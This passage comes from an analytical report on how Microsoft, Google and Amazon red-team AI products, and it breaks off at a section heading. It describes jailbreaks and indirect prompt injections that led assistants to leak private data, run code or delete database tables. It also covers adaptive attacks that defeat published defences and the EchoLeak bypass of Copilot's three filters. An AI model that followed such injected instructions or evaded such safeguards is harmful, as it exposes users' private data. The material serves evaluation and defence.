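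None of these accounts gives the dates of the researchers' tests. If they tested the model before 9 June, the results did not prevent its release on Bedrock. If they tested it later, customers had access before Amazon had finished looking for problems of this kind.

Accounts differ on how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security firm, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a normal defender would ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and dismissed the findings as isolated.

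Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but its comparison with other models is relevant evidence. If anyone could get the same help from an older model, the uplift was small. Amazon had still found a gap in the safeguards, because they allowed something Anthropic had meant them to block.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. One provider's testing therefore changed a product that three providers sell, because the repaired model returned to Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Amazon's, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

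In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, chief information security officer Amy Herzog says that the AWS AI Red Team worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections before the model came back. She concludes that the new guardrails further reduce the risk of misuse. She doesn't say how many attacks the team tried, how many still worked, or whether the team does similar work on less prominent models.

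Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun developing a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The scale could fill a gap in Microsoft's bug bar, which excludes responses that reach only the attacker. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

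Other controls on Bedrock apply after release. AWS may use automated tools to detect abuse, and it stores customers' inputs and outputs for certain models, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic also requires extra safety review, data retention and access rules for some models wherever customers use them. One of these models is Fable 5.1, which AWS added to Bedrock in September (AWS, 2026). These measures may catch misuse, but they don't show how thoroughly AWS tested a model before offering it.

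### The three providers compared

"Undisclosed" in the table means that the company's published accounts of its testing don't include the information. The company may still have it.

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | AI Red Team | AI Red Team, often working with the conventional red team | Nova Responsible AI and internal security teams; AWS AI Red Team |
| Targets | High-risk products, flagship models and copilots | AI systems that Alphabet owns and manages; selection rule undisclosed | Nova models and at least one outside model; wider selection undisclosed |
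| Counts published | 67 operations in 2024, more than 100 in 2025 | Undisclosed | Number of operations undisclosed; sizes of some Nova studies published |
| Findings published | Selected cases and figures; totals by severity undisclosed | Types of attack and general lessons; red-team findings by product undisclosed | Capability scores and some failures; totals for security flaws undisclosed |
| Independence | Separate from product teams | Dedicated team; authority over releases undisclosed | Amazon staff, with outside reviewers for weapons and AI research; AWS team's authority over releases undisclosed |

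Outside reviewers make Amazon's Nova results more credible, but they were not equally independent. Nemesys ran its own study of Nova 2.0 Lite, whereas METR based its conclusion mainly on results Amazon supplied. Amazon's own security teams made the judgement on cyberattacks.

Amazon's commercial interests are more complicated for Fable 5 because it is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its models. Amazon reported this flaw to the government within days of the launch, even though its position might have tempted it to keep quiet and the report helped take a product off its own service.

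## Case reports of vulnerabilities found by internal teams

Microsoft and Google have each published a few accounts of flaws their own staff found in their AI products. Amazon's best-known finding was the gap in the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, another company's model. The fullest accounts are in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, where Microsoft's AI Red Team describes five case studies and, more briefly, a sixth operation.

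### An outdated component in a video service

In the clearest security case, Microsoft's testers looked for conventional weaknesses in an application that used generative AI to process uploaded videos. They found an old version of FFmpeg, a free program for reading and converting video. That version left the application open to server-side request forgery (SSRF), a well-known kind of attack.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to fetch something on their behalf. A company's internal systems often refuse connections from the public internet but accept them from the company's own servers, so an outsider may be able to reach an internal database through a server that will request any address it is given.

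In this case, the attacker would upload a specially made video file. Processing it could cause the service to contact internal resources and return details about them, which might help the attacker gain more privileges in the system. The red team records the impact as unauthorised privilege escalation but describes this only as a possibility in its account of the case, so we don't know how far the testers got.

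The developers updated FFmpeg to a secure version, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment where it couldn't reach network resources. Isolation probably matters more in the long run, because someone is likely to find another flaw in a program as complicated as FFmpeg, and an isolated copy can't contact internal systems.

The attack could have worked on an ordinary video converter with the same component, since it didn't involve fooling a model. A routine scan for outdated software might have found the problem more cheaply than a red team. Still, the case is a good argument for testing whole products, because testers who only sent prompts to the model would have had no reason to look at the video software.

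### Extracting private data in several stages

In another operation, Microsoft's testers combined several weaknesses in one system. They first learned about functions in the system's internal code by prompting it in languages that are scarce in training data. They then used an indirect prompt injection to generate a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data from the system.

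Testing the model alone could have revealed at most the first two stages, and neither would have looked very serious. An attacker gains little from knowing about an internal function they can't call, or from a script that nothing runs, and a model tested by itself has no users' files to leak. The harm depended on the surrounding software, which ran the script and let it reach private data. A conventional security test that ignored the model would probably have missed the attack too, because the attacker got in through the model.

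Developers could have stopped this attack at several points, for example by running generated code without access to user data. The red team doesn't name the product or say what its developers changed.

The testers wrote the injections by hand. Many academic researchers instead use gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal workings to calculate how to change an input to get a desired output. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. The red team found basic techniques often worked as well or better, so an attacker might be able to carry out a similar attack without access to the model's weights.

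The choice of language may also have affected the results. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models, it found that safety training given only in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team didn't know whether this would hold for languages with much less training text.

### The BlueHat India cases

Three more security cases appear in *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), the abstract of a talk at BlueHat India, a Microsoft security conference, about the red team's work.

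In one case, an internal team found credentials, such as passwords or access keys, in Copilot's source code. Anyone who can read the code can use them. Developers normally have to cancel exposed credentials as well as delete them from the code, because old versions may still contain them.

The red team also used a jailbreak to execute code in Code Interpreter, a feature that lets a model write and run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The feature is meant to run code, so the severity depends on what that code could reach. The attack might have done little harm in a sealed environment that held only the user's own files, but it could have been critical if the code could get out of that environment. The abstract doesn't give enough detail to tell which was the case.

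In the third case, a simple jailbreak could have led to tables being deleted from a live production database that had Copilot turned on. Unlike a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text, this one would have harmed someone else, the database's owner, by destroying data. Giving the assistant read-only access to the database would prevent this, although some customers may want an assistant that can make changes.

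These cases are weaker evidence than the video service case because the abstract describes each in only a phrase or two and mentions no fix. The speakers also gave traditional security failures "top billing" over prompt injection. Those failures may have been more common or more serious, but the abstract gives no counts to support either reading.

### Google's findings in Vertex AI

Google's clearest internal case comes from its Cloud Vulnerability Research team, which is separate from its AI Red Team. Before launching its Gemini models in 2023, Google assigned these researchers to Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI applications. According to Venables (2024) in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, they found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Google fixed these and changed parts of the platform's architecture to make it harder to attack.

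Venables, then Google Cloud's chief information security officer, didn't say how many flaws there were or how severe they were. The researchers later found similar vulnerabilities in another large cloud provider's tuning architecture, the systems that customers use to train a model further on their own data. The flaws in Vertex AI were therefore probably in its tuning systems too. A weakness there could be serious because a provider runs tuning jobs for many customers, and those jobs handle private data and produce models that customers may not want to share.

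The discovery at the second provider is unusual because it suggests that one company's internal testing had missed flaws that another company's staff could find. The similarity of the flaws on the two platforms also suggests that the cause was more likely a common way of designing such systems than one engineer's mistake. Google reported the flaws through the second provider's normal disclosure process. The provider's name and response are not public.

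Venables used the case to argue that AI companies should publish flaws after fixing them, since the same flaws may otherwise remain on other platforms. Google published its approach to Vertex AI so that outside researchers could learn from it and find new vulnerabilities.

Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found two more flaws, both in Vertex AI. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for February 2026 describe another that could have let an attacker run code in other customers' systems without logging in.

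The dates don't establish that the Vertex AI case was testing before release. Customers had been using Vertex AI since 2021, two years before Gemini. Google's researchers may have fixed the flaws before any customer used Gemini on the platform, but some of them may already have exposed customers using it for other models.

### Ordinary and AI-specific flaws

As a simple test, a flaw is ordinary rather than AI-specific if it would remain after the developers replaced the model with conventional software. The outdated FFmpeg and the exposed credentials would both remain. Microsoft lists these among the usual results of poor security engineering, along with badly handled errors, unchecked inputs and outputs, and insecure encryption of network traffic.

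The data extraction, the Code Interpreter attack and the database deletion combine old security mistakes with a new way to exploit them. The mistakes are running untrusted code with access to private data and giving a program more power over a database than it needs. The model lets a stranger exploit them by writing ordinary sentences.

Engineers can usually remove an ordinary flaw, as they did by updating FFmpeg, but they have no equivalent update for prompt injection. The red team recommends sanitizing inputs and training models to prioritize developers' instructions over other text, but expects these measures only to reduce the risk. It cites theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it.

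The red team therefore advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted text can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in its input. Conventional defences still help. For example, the isolation that protects against a malicious video file would also help against a malicious script.

### Four cases of harmful output

The other four case studies in Microsoft's paper concern responsible AI harms. Nobody broke into a system in any of them.

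In the first case, testers examined a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused to produce illegal content when they asked in a text prompt, but often complied when the request appeared inside an image. The team blamed insufficient safety training. The case shows that a safeguard can work for one kind of input and fail for another. The team doesn't report how often the model complied, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

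In the second case, the red team tested whether scammers could automate their work. The team got an advanced language model to accept the goal of deceiving someone, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. The test showed that a criminal could build such a system from readily available parts, but it didn't measure how many people the system would deceive. The impacts the team lists, financial loss and identity theft, are predictions.

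In the third case, team members posed as users in distress, including some who talked of harming themselves. The testers name poor safety training as the weakness and possible damage to the user's mental health as the impact, but describe no harmful reply. The case is therefore evidence of what the team tests for, but only weak evidence that it found a flaw. In a related example from the BlueHat India talk, the team assessed whether GPT-4o, which could handle audio and video, might form a romantic relationship with a user.

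Finally, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. It wrote prompts describing people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. This was the most systematic of the four tests, because repeating a prompt can reveal patterns that don't show in a single image. But the team published only four sample images and no totals, so readers can't calculate the size of the bias.

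### Reproducing and grading a harm

If a known flaw exists in one version of FFmpeg, an engineer can check the version number and test the flaw again after an update. A generative model may respond differently each time to the same prompt, so a single harmful reply reveals little about how often the problem occurs. If attempts are independent,

chance of seeing no failure = (1 − failure rate)^(number of attempts).

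If a failure occurs in 1% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 90% chance of missing it. The tester would need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%.

Confirming a repair is difficult because the same prompt may cause a failure only some of the time. A failure that still occurs 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of not appearing in 50 attempts. Even a much longer test with one prompt wouldn't show that a slightly different prompt was safe, because the testers usually don't know why the original prompt caused the failure.

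Fixes can also have side effects. In one example from the talk, the more the team tried to stop a facial recognition model from using faces, the more it relied on clothing. A test that checked only whether the model still used faces could have passed it.

To grade a harm, testers must decide what the right output would be. In the gender-bias test, one reasonable person might want the generator to show equal numbers of men and women as bosses, while another might want it to match the actual workforce. The same 50 images could pass by one standard and fail by the other. Few people would disagree about whether an outsider should be able to read a company's internal files.

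Some harms also need specialists to judge them. The red team found that language models could do simple grading, such as recognising hate speech, but were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In one example in the talk, the team's tool PyRIT saved almost 160 hours of manual testing, but its automatic scorer often failed in tests for responsible AI harms. Faster testing may therefore just leave people with more replies to grade.

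Microsoft's team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on written guidelines for testing replies to distressed users. The guidelines would list the situations to test, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harms by severity. They should make testers more consistent, though the experts would still have to decide which replies are acceptable and which are risky.

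The difference from security flaws is one of degree. The data-extraction attack relied on a model's behaviour, so it may not have worked every time. But one success was enough to prove that private data could leave the system, and nobody had to debate whether that was harmful.

### How the providers selected and dated the cases

The table lists what is public about the fix and timing in each case. "Partly" means the attack used the model to exploit a weakness in the software around it.

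| Case | Specific to AI? | Fix | Found before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated video component | No | Updated and isolated the component | Not stated |
| Extraction of private data | Partly | Not stated | Not stated |
| Credentials in Copilot's source code | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Code execution in Code Interpreter | Partly | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deletion of database tables | Partly | Not stated | Not stated |
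| Vertex AI vulnerabilities | Not stated | Repaired the flaws and changed the architecture | Work assigned before Gemini's launch; discovery undated |
| Image jailbreak | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Automated scam | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Distressed users | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gender bias | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

The security cases are good evidence that internal teams find exploitable flaws. Companies have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products, and the video case includes a recognised type of flaw, a plausible route to harm and a specific fix. However, outsiders can't check most of the details because Microsoft doesn't name the products in its case studies.

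Microsoft and Google chose which cases to publish. A company may prefer flaws that it has already fixed, or ones that make its testers look skilful, and leave out findings that it ignored or fixed too late. Microsoft also wanted its five case studies to illustrate a wide range of risks and the ontology it uses to record them. One of the five is a conventional flaw, but we can't infer from this that only a fifth of the red team's findings are conventional. The BlueHat India speakers, who gave such flaws the most prominence, may have had a very different mix of findings in mind.

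We also can't calculate from these selected cases how often testing finds a serious flaw. The Microsoft team could have reported the same cases whether all its other operations found nothing or all found something critical. Google has published a more useful kind of figure for outside reports. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counts over 140 reports on Google's generative AI products, about one in six of which led a product team to make a change. Neither company gives an equivalent figure for these internal programmes.

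The missing dates make it especially hard to judge testing before release. Microsoft tests some products again after release, so its testers could have found the old FFmpeg either before customers could upload videos or after launch. A discovery after launch would still have protected customers from then on, but it would mean that the checks before release had failed. Microsoft could resolve this by stating whether each flaw was found before or after release, which would give attackers almost no help once the developers had fixed the flaw.

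## Measurements of how well testing methods find failures

Case reports show that internal teams find flaws, but not how many they miss or how well their repairs hold up. Testers need counts to learn this, and they usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that a person or an automated judge decides have succeeded. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have all published such rates, some comparing a model before and after repairs and others comparing human and automated attackers.

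### The Phi-3 test-and-fix cycles

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 models for release. The developers trained a model on examples of safe behaviour, ran benchmarks, and gave the best candidates to Microsoft's AI Red Team to attack. They then wrote new training examples to address what the team had found. Microsoft says it repeated this cycle several times but doesn't give the number.

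The red team imitated two kinds of user, one who asks directly for harmful content and one who uses well-known tricks to get around a refusal. It tested both in single prompts and in longer conversations. The team's tool PyRIT automated much of the testing and scored the replies, and team members checked the scores by hand.

Microsoft measured the overall effect of the safety work by testing models with and without it on a set of the red team's prompts. The share of harmful replies was 75% lower on average after several rounds. The absolute percentages were higher than ordinary users would see, because the testers had written the prompts to provoke harmful replies.

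The 75% reflects the whole process, including safety training on public datasets unrelated to the red team. A comparison with a model that had only the public training would have isolated the red team's contribution. Microsoft also doesn't say whether it kept any of the test prompts separate when the developers wrote training examples in response to the red team's reports. The result is therefore good evidence that the developers fixed much of what the testers found, but weaker evidence that they fixed similar problems the testers hadn't found.

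A model can also give fewer harmful replies because it refuses too much. On a separate test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of unsafe prompts and 26% of harmless ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79% of unsafe prompts and 12% of harmless ones. A team that counted only harmful replies would prefer Phi-3-small, but its users might not, because it refuses more harmless prompts.

A later version, Phi-3.5-MoE, still produced hate speech and violent content during extended role-play in all four languages that the red team tested, including English. The team spent two weeks on the next generation, Phi-4, and found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more safety training, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). Some automated attacks that the team had developed on Phi-3-medium didn't work on Phi-4. This was encouraging, but a real attacker would develop attacks on Phi-4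 itself.

### Google's tests of Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured how much difference that makes. They tested attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads.

In a typical scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email that an attacker has written. The conversation already contains private information, such as the user's passport number. The attack counts as a success only if Gemini calls a working function that sends the correct information to the attacker, which a program can check reliably.

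The researchers invented 2,000 conversations for each scenario. Three automated methods, called TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search, each looked for a single piece of hostile text that would work in as many conversations as possible. This requirement is realistic because a criminal might send the same email to thousands of people without knowing what they have told their assistants. The researchers then tested the text on 500 conversations they had set aside, which the methods had not used, and reported each method's best result.

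At least one method succeeded in more than 70% of the test conversations in every scenario against Gemini 2.0 with no defences. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop. Google tested the model without the guardrails in its products, so attacks on customers would succeed less often.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. The table shows the attack success rates for the Flash versions of both models when the target was a passport number. The researchers developed new attacks for each model.

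| Scenario | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%. They seem to mean percentage points, since the average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can use whichever method works best, and by that measure Gemini 2.5 was much safer with email but hardly safer with the calendar. Google had included the email function in the training but not the calendar function, which may explain part of the difference. The training did carry over to the calendar to some extent, since the other two methods became much less successful there too.

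The researchers also tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only this test. The 18% covers a large mixture of attacks and the 94.6% is for the best attack in one scenario, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much adapting helps. It is still a strong reason not to rely on old attacks, which a provider can use to check that an old flaw hasn't returned but which reveal little about what a new attacker could do.

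Researchers tested eight defences added around Gemini 2.0, first with attacks developed against the undefended model and then with attacks adapted to each defence. In 16 of 24 combinations, the adapted attack did at least as well as the original. In the other eight, the original did better, perhaps because the defence gave the attack method misleading feedback without making the model much safer. Testers therefore need to try both original and adapted attacks.

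In the calendar scenario, a simple reminder not to reveal private information worked well as a defence, holding TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. However, the reminder could get in the way when users want an assistant to share private information, for example to send a passport number to a travel agent.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defences published by other researchers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

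Shi and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. So a provider that upgrades the model behind an email assistant can't assume the new version is as secure as the old one.

### What the tools do and what people still do

Google's team found its first successful attacks on Gemini by hand, but couldn't keep up with new versions of the model that way. Microsoft had the same problem when its number of products grew, and now has several tools for automated testing.

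| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| PyRIT | Produces variations of test prompts, holds conversations with the target and scores the replies |
| AI Red Teaming Agent | Uses PyRIT to test a customer's model or application in Microsoft's Foundry service, and reports an attack success rate |
| ASSERT | Turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests that a team can run |
| RAMPART | Repeats tests to check whether a system still meets its developers' safety and security claims |

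PyRIT and the AI Red Teaming Agent are used to find failures, while ASSERT and RAMPART mainly check that a system behaves as its developers specified. Such checks can miss requirements that the developers didn't write down. For example, if nobody wrote that an email assistant must not forward calendar invitations, ASSERT may not test for it. Microsoft introduced ASSERT and RAMPART in its 2026 Transparency Report but did not say how many failures either had found.

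People still decide which harms to look for, combine weaknesses in different parts of a product, judge replies on specialised subjects, and imagine how a reply would feel to the person who receives it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* warns that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material and need to be able to step away from it. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares testers' work to content moderation and argues that automation should support their judgement instead of replacing it, partly because the field has no standard definition of success.

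*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attacks on a series of security challenges. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation did best on challenges that required systematic searching, while people sometimes did better on those that required creativity. People who succeeded by hand were sometimes about five times faster than automated attacks. But only 5.2% of the users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled than the rest, so some of the 22-point difference is probably due to skill rather than automation.

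OpenAI, whose models Microsoft hosts, compared human and automated attacks more directly. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack other models. They took scenarios from a 2025 indirect prompt injection competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had their model write new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. The model succeeded in far more scenarios than the people had.

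Practice against the target accounts for some of this. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it first, and considerably better when it could test its attempts on the target. GPT-Red, which could also test its attempts, did better still. The competition had also already defined the scenarios it worked in. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better, since people may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't.

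In the competition that Nasr and colleagues held, which had more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI compared average success rates, while a crowd needs only one member to succeed in each scenario. The two studies suggest that providers could use automation to attack known scenarios thoroughly and leave people more time to look for new ones.

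OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time. This is a large improvement, although an attacker that OpenAI hadn't trained against might do better. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, but this is weaker evidence because people had written those attacks for older models, and a fixed set of old attacks had made Gemini 2.5 look safer than it was.

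### Why one clean test proves little

If trials are independent and each has the same chance of failure, a system with a 1% failure rate would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. A team that runs 300 trials of its email assistant and sees no failure can therefore put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

A rate well below 1% can still matter. The chance of seeing a flaw that occurs in 0.1% of uses at least once in 300 trials is

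1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%.

So the team would probably release the assistant without seeing the flaw, and could then expect it to occur 1,000 times in a million uses. The table shows how slowly the evidence improves.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a 0.1% flaw at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

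When more than a few dozen trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Automated tools make 3,000 trials practical for many products. But to show that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses, a team would need about three million trials without a failure, which is infeasible if a person has to judge the replies. For failures that rare, the team has to rely more on limiting the damage and on monitoring after release.

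These calculations assume that the trials resemble what customers will do, that the product stays the same, and that the judge notices every failure. They also assume that the trials are independent, which is an easy assumption to violate. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 emails tested ten times each. If the result depends almost entirely on the email, the team learns about as much as it would from 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

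An adaptive attacker breaks the assumptions more than ordinary users do. Ordinary users send the assistant whatever emails they receive, but an attacker looks for emails that cause a failure and learns from each attempt. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that in the earlier rounds of automated attacks, those that most resembled a previous success did 13 to 14 percentage points better than those that most resembled a previous failure. Each attempt therefore depends on earlier ones, and the chance of success can rise as the attacker continues.

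If one email in a thousand reliably hijacks the assistant, an attacker who finds it can send it to everyone, and if an email works only once in a thousand attempts, the attacker can send it thousands of times. The 1% upper bound from 300 trials without a failure may therefore describe ordinary use fairly well, but it does not limit a determined attacker's success rate.

Adding trials of the same kind doesn't solve this, because they would only measure more precisely how well old attacks worked. Google's 18% came from 1,799 prompts, so its margin of error would already be only about two percentage points if the prompts were independent.

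### Attack success rates that cannot be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, found that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. One study it examined concluded that a new jailbreak method was more effective than an older one because the new method had a success rate of 0.89 on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model and the older one had 0.31.

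The two figures measure different things. For each harmful request, the new method produced 392 responses, and an automated scorer picked the most promising one for the judge. The older method produced a single final response. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

A method that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The new method might still be better, but these figures can't show that it is.

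The researchers then tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 plain requests 50 times to a smaller version of Llama 2, at a setting that makes its replies more random. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. Much of the apparent power of a sophisticated jailbreak may therefore come from trying many times.

A single-attempt success rate suggests how often a casual user would get past the safeguards, while a rate over hundreds of attempts suggests what a persistent attacker could achieve. If a provider reports that attacks on its assistant succeed 2% of the time, customers can interpret that figure only if they know how many attempts the attacker had.

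The choice of test requests can also distort the rate, because a model could score badly just by answering reasonable questions. The 160 requests came from an earlier study, which had presented all of them as violations of AI companies' policies. Of the ten about political activities, the Microsoft researchers judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

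Then there is the judge, which is often another AI model. For single attempts,

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge detects × true rate) + (share of failed attacks it counts as successes × (1 − true rate)).

The researchers give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge detects 90% of successful attacks but also counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rate is 0.60. On the second, it detects 76% and miscounts 16%, so the measured rate is 0.46. A customer would wrongly choose the second system as safer.

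The example is hypothetical, but judges do treat systems differently. The researchers report that two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The remedy is to compare the judge's decisions with human decisions, separately for each system and attack method, and to correct the rates if the errors differ.

Errors by the judge matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose an assistant fails in 0.1% of trials, and the judge detects 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. The measured failure rate would be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the flagged replies would be false alarms. In 3,000 trials the judge would flag about 33 replies, so a person could check them all. Finding the failures the judge missed is harder, because the person would have to search through the other 2,967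 replies.

Microsoft mentions this research in its Transparency Report, which says that common approaches "can lead to unreliable conclusions about system safety". It built ASSERT on the same measurement framework. We would still need to see ASSERT's results checked against human judgements to know how much it helps.

One successful attack is enough to prove that a flaw exists. The attack success rate matters when a provider says that a repair worked or that its new model is safer than the last one.

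### Using AI to find flaws in code

Microsoft also uses AI to look for ordinary software flaws, and in 2026 it set out to expand this work with more advanced models. This work is separate from red teaming an AI product, because the AI does the testing and the software being tested may contain no AI.

Microsoft's *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape* announced a plan to add models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the SDL so that developers could find and fix more vulnerabilities earlier. The Microsoft Security Response Center handles vulnerabilities found this way like any others. Microsoft applies the fixes to its cloud services automatically, but customers who run its software on their own machines have to install updates. The company reported that Mythos did substantially better than earlier models on its CTI-REALM benchmark, which tests attack detection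 rather than the ability to find flaws in code.

Microsoft (2026) reported at its Build conference in June that MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised AI agents, scored 96.55% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce known flaws in open-source software. MDASH's agents search code for vulnerabilities and then try to prove that an attacker could exploit them. Its score had risen by roughly 10% in less than three weeks.

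This result suggests that AI can now do much of the work of confirming a vulnerability. It doesn't measure how many unknown flaws MDASH would find in Microsoft's own products or how many false alarms it would raise, and the announcement gives no figures for either. False alarms matter because, as Microsoft warned, a large volume of findings can overwhelm developers unless someone prioritizes them.

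A code scanner run on the email assistant might find that one customer's login opens another customer's mailbox, or that a component mishandles a malicious attachment. It would be much less likely to find that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email, because that weakness is in the model's behaviour and can exist even when the code is correct.

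## Flaws found by outsiders in released products

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that Microsoft 365 Copilot would follow instructions hidden in an email. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted the assistant by mid-2024, so whatever testing Microsoft did before release had apparently missed the problem. Reports like this are the most direct public evidence of what such testing misses, but outsiders who find a flaw usually can't tell when it appeared or whether the company already knew about it.

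### EchoLeak

Aim Security named the flaw EchoLeak. An attacker could exploit it by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with business documents, follow the instructions and send private information to the attacker's server. Copilot could read whatever the employee could, so the attacker might have obtained internal files and messages.

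Microsoft had prepared for attacks of this kind with three defences in Copilot: a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule limiting which websites the interface could contact. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how Aim Security got past all three. Each defence stopped the obvious version of an attack but not a variant, so a tester who tried only the obvious versions could have concluded that all three worked.

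Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 (critical) on the standard ten-point scale for vulnerabilities, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both describe an attack over the network that needs no privileges or user action, so the gap presumably comes from different estimates of the damage.

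Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025, about four months after Aim Security's report, and published an advisory in June. Reddy and Gujral call the patches "emergency" ones, but that description fits poorly with their own timeline. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. It reported no known exploitation, but the attack left victims no visible sign that data had been taken, so the evidence comes almost entirely from what Microsoft could see in its records.

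Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw before EchoLeak, although Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier flaw, which a researcher reported in the same product in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with a hostile email and ended with private data leaving the user's inbox, but the user had to click on a link. Aim Security found a way past Microsoft's newer defences that needed no click. Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, could also leak data through links, and Amazon responded by no longer displaying them as links.

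After EchoLeak, the security firm Varonis found another critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary from June 2026, describes how an attacker could combine prompt injection with ordinary web flaws to steal emails and authentication codes. Microsoft patched the flaw, but outsiders have now found at least three ways to get private data out of Copilot in three years. This suggests that Microsoft has been closing individual routes while the underlying weakness remains.

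This fits Microsoft's description of its approach. Microsoft limits the damage from injections that succeed, and it can also completely block a particular method of extracting data once someone identifies it. Outside reports are one way it learns which methods to block.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

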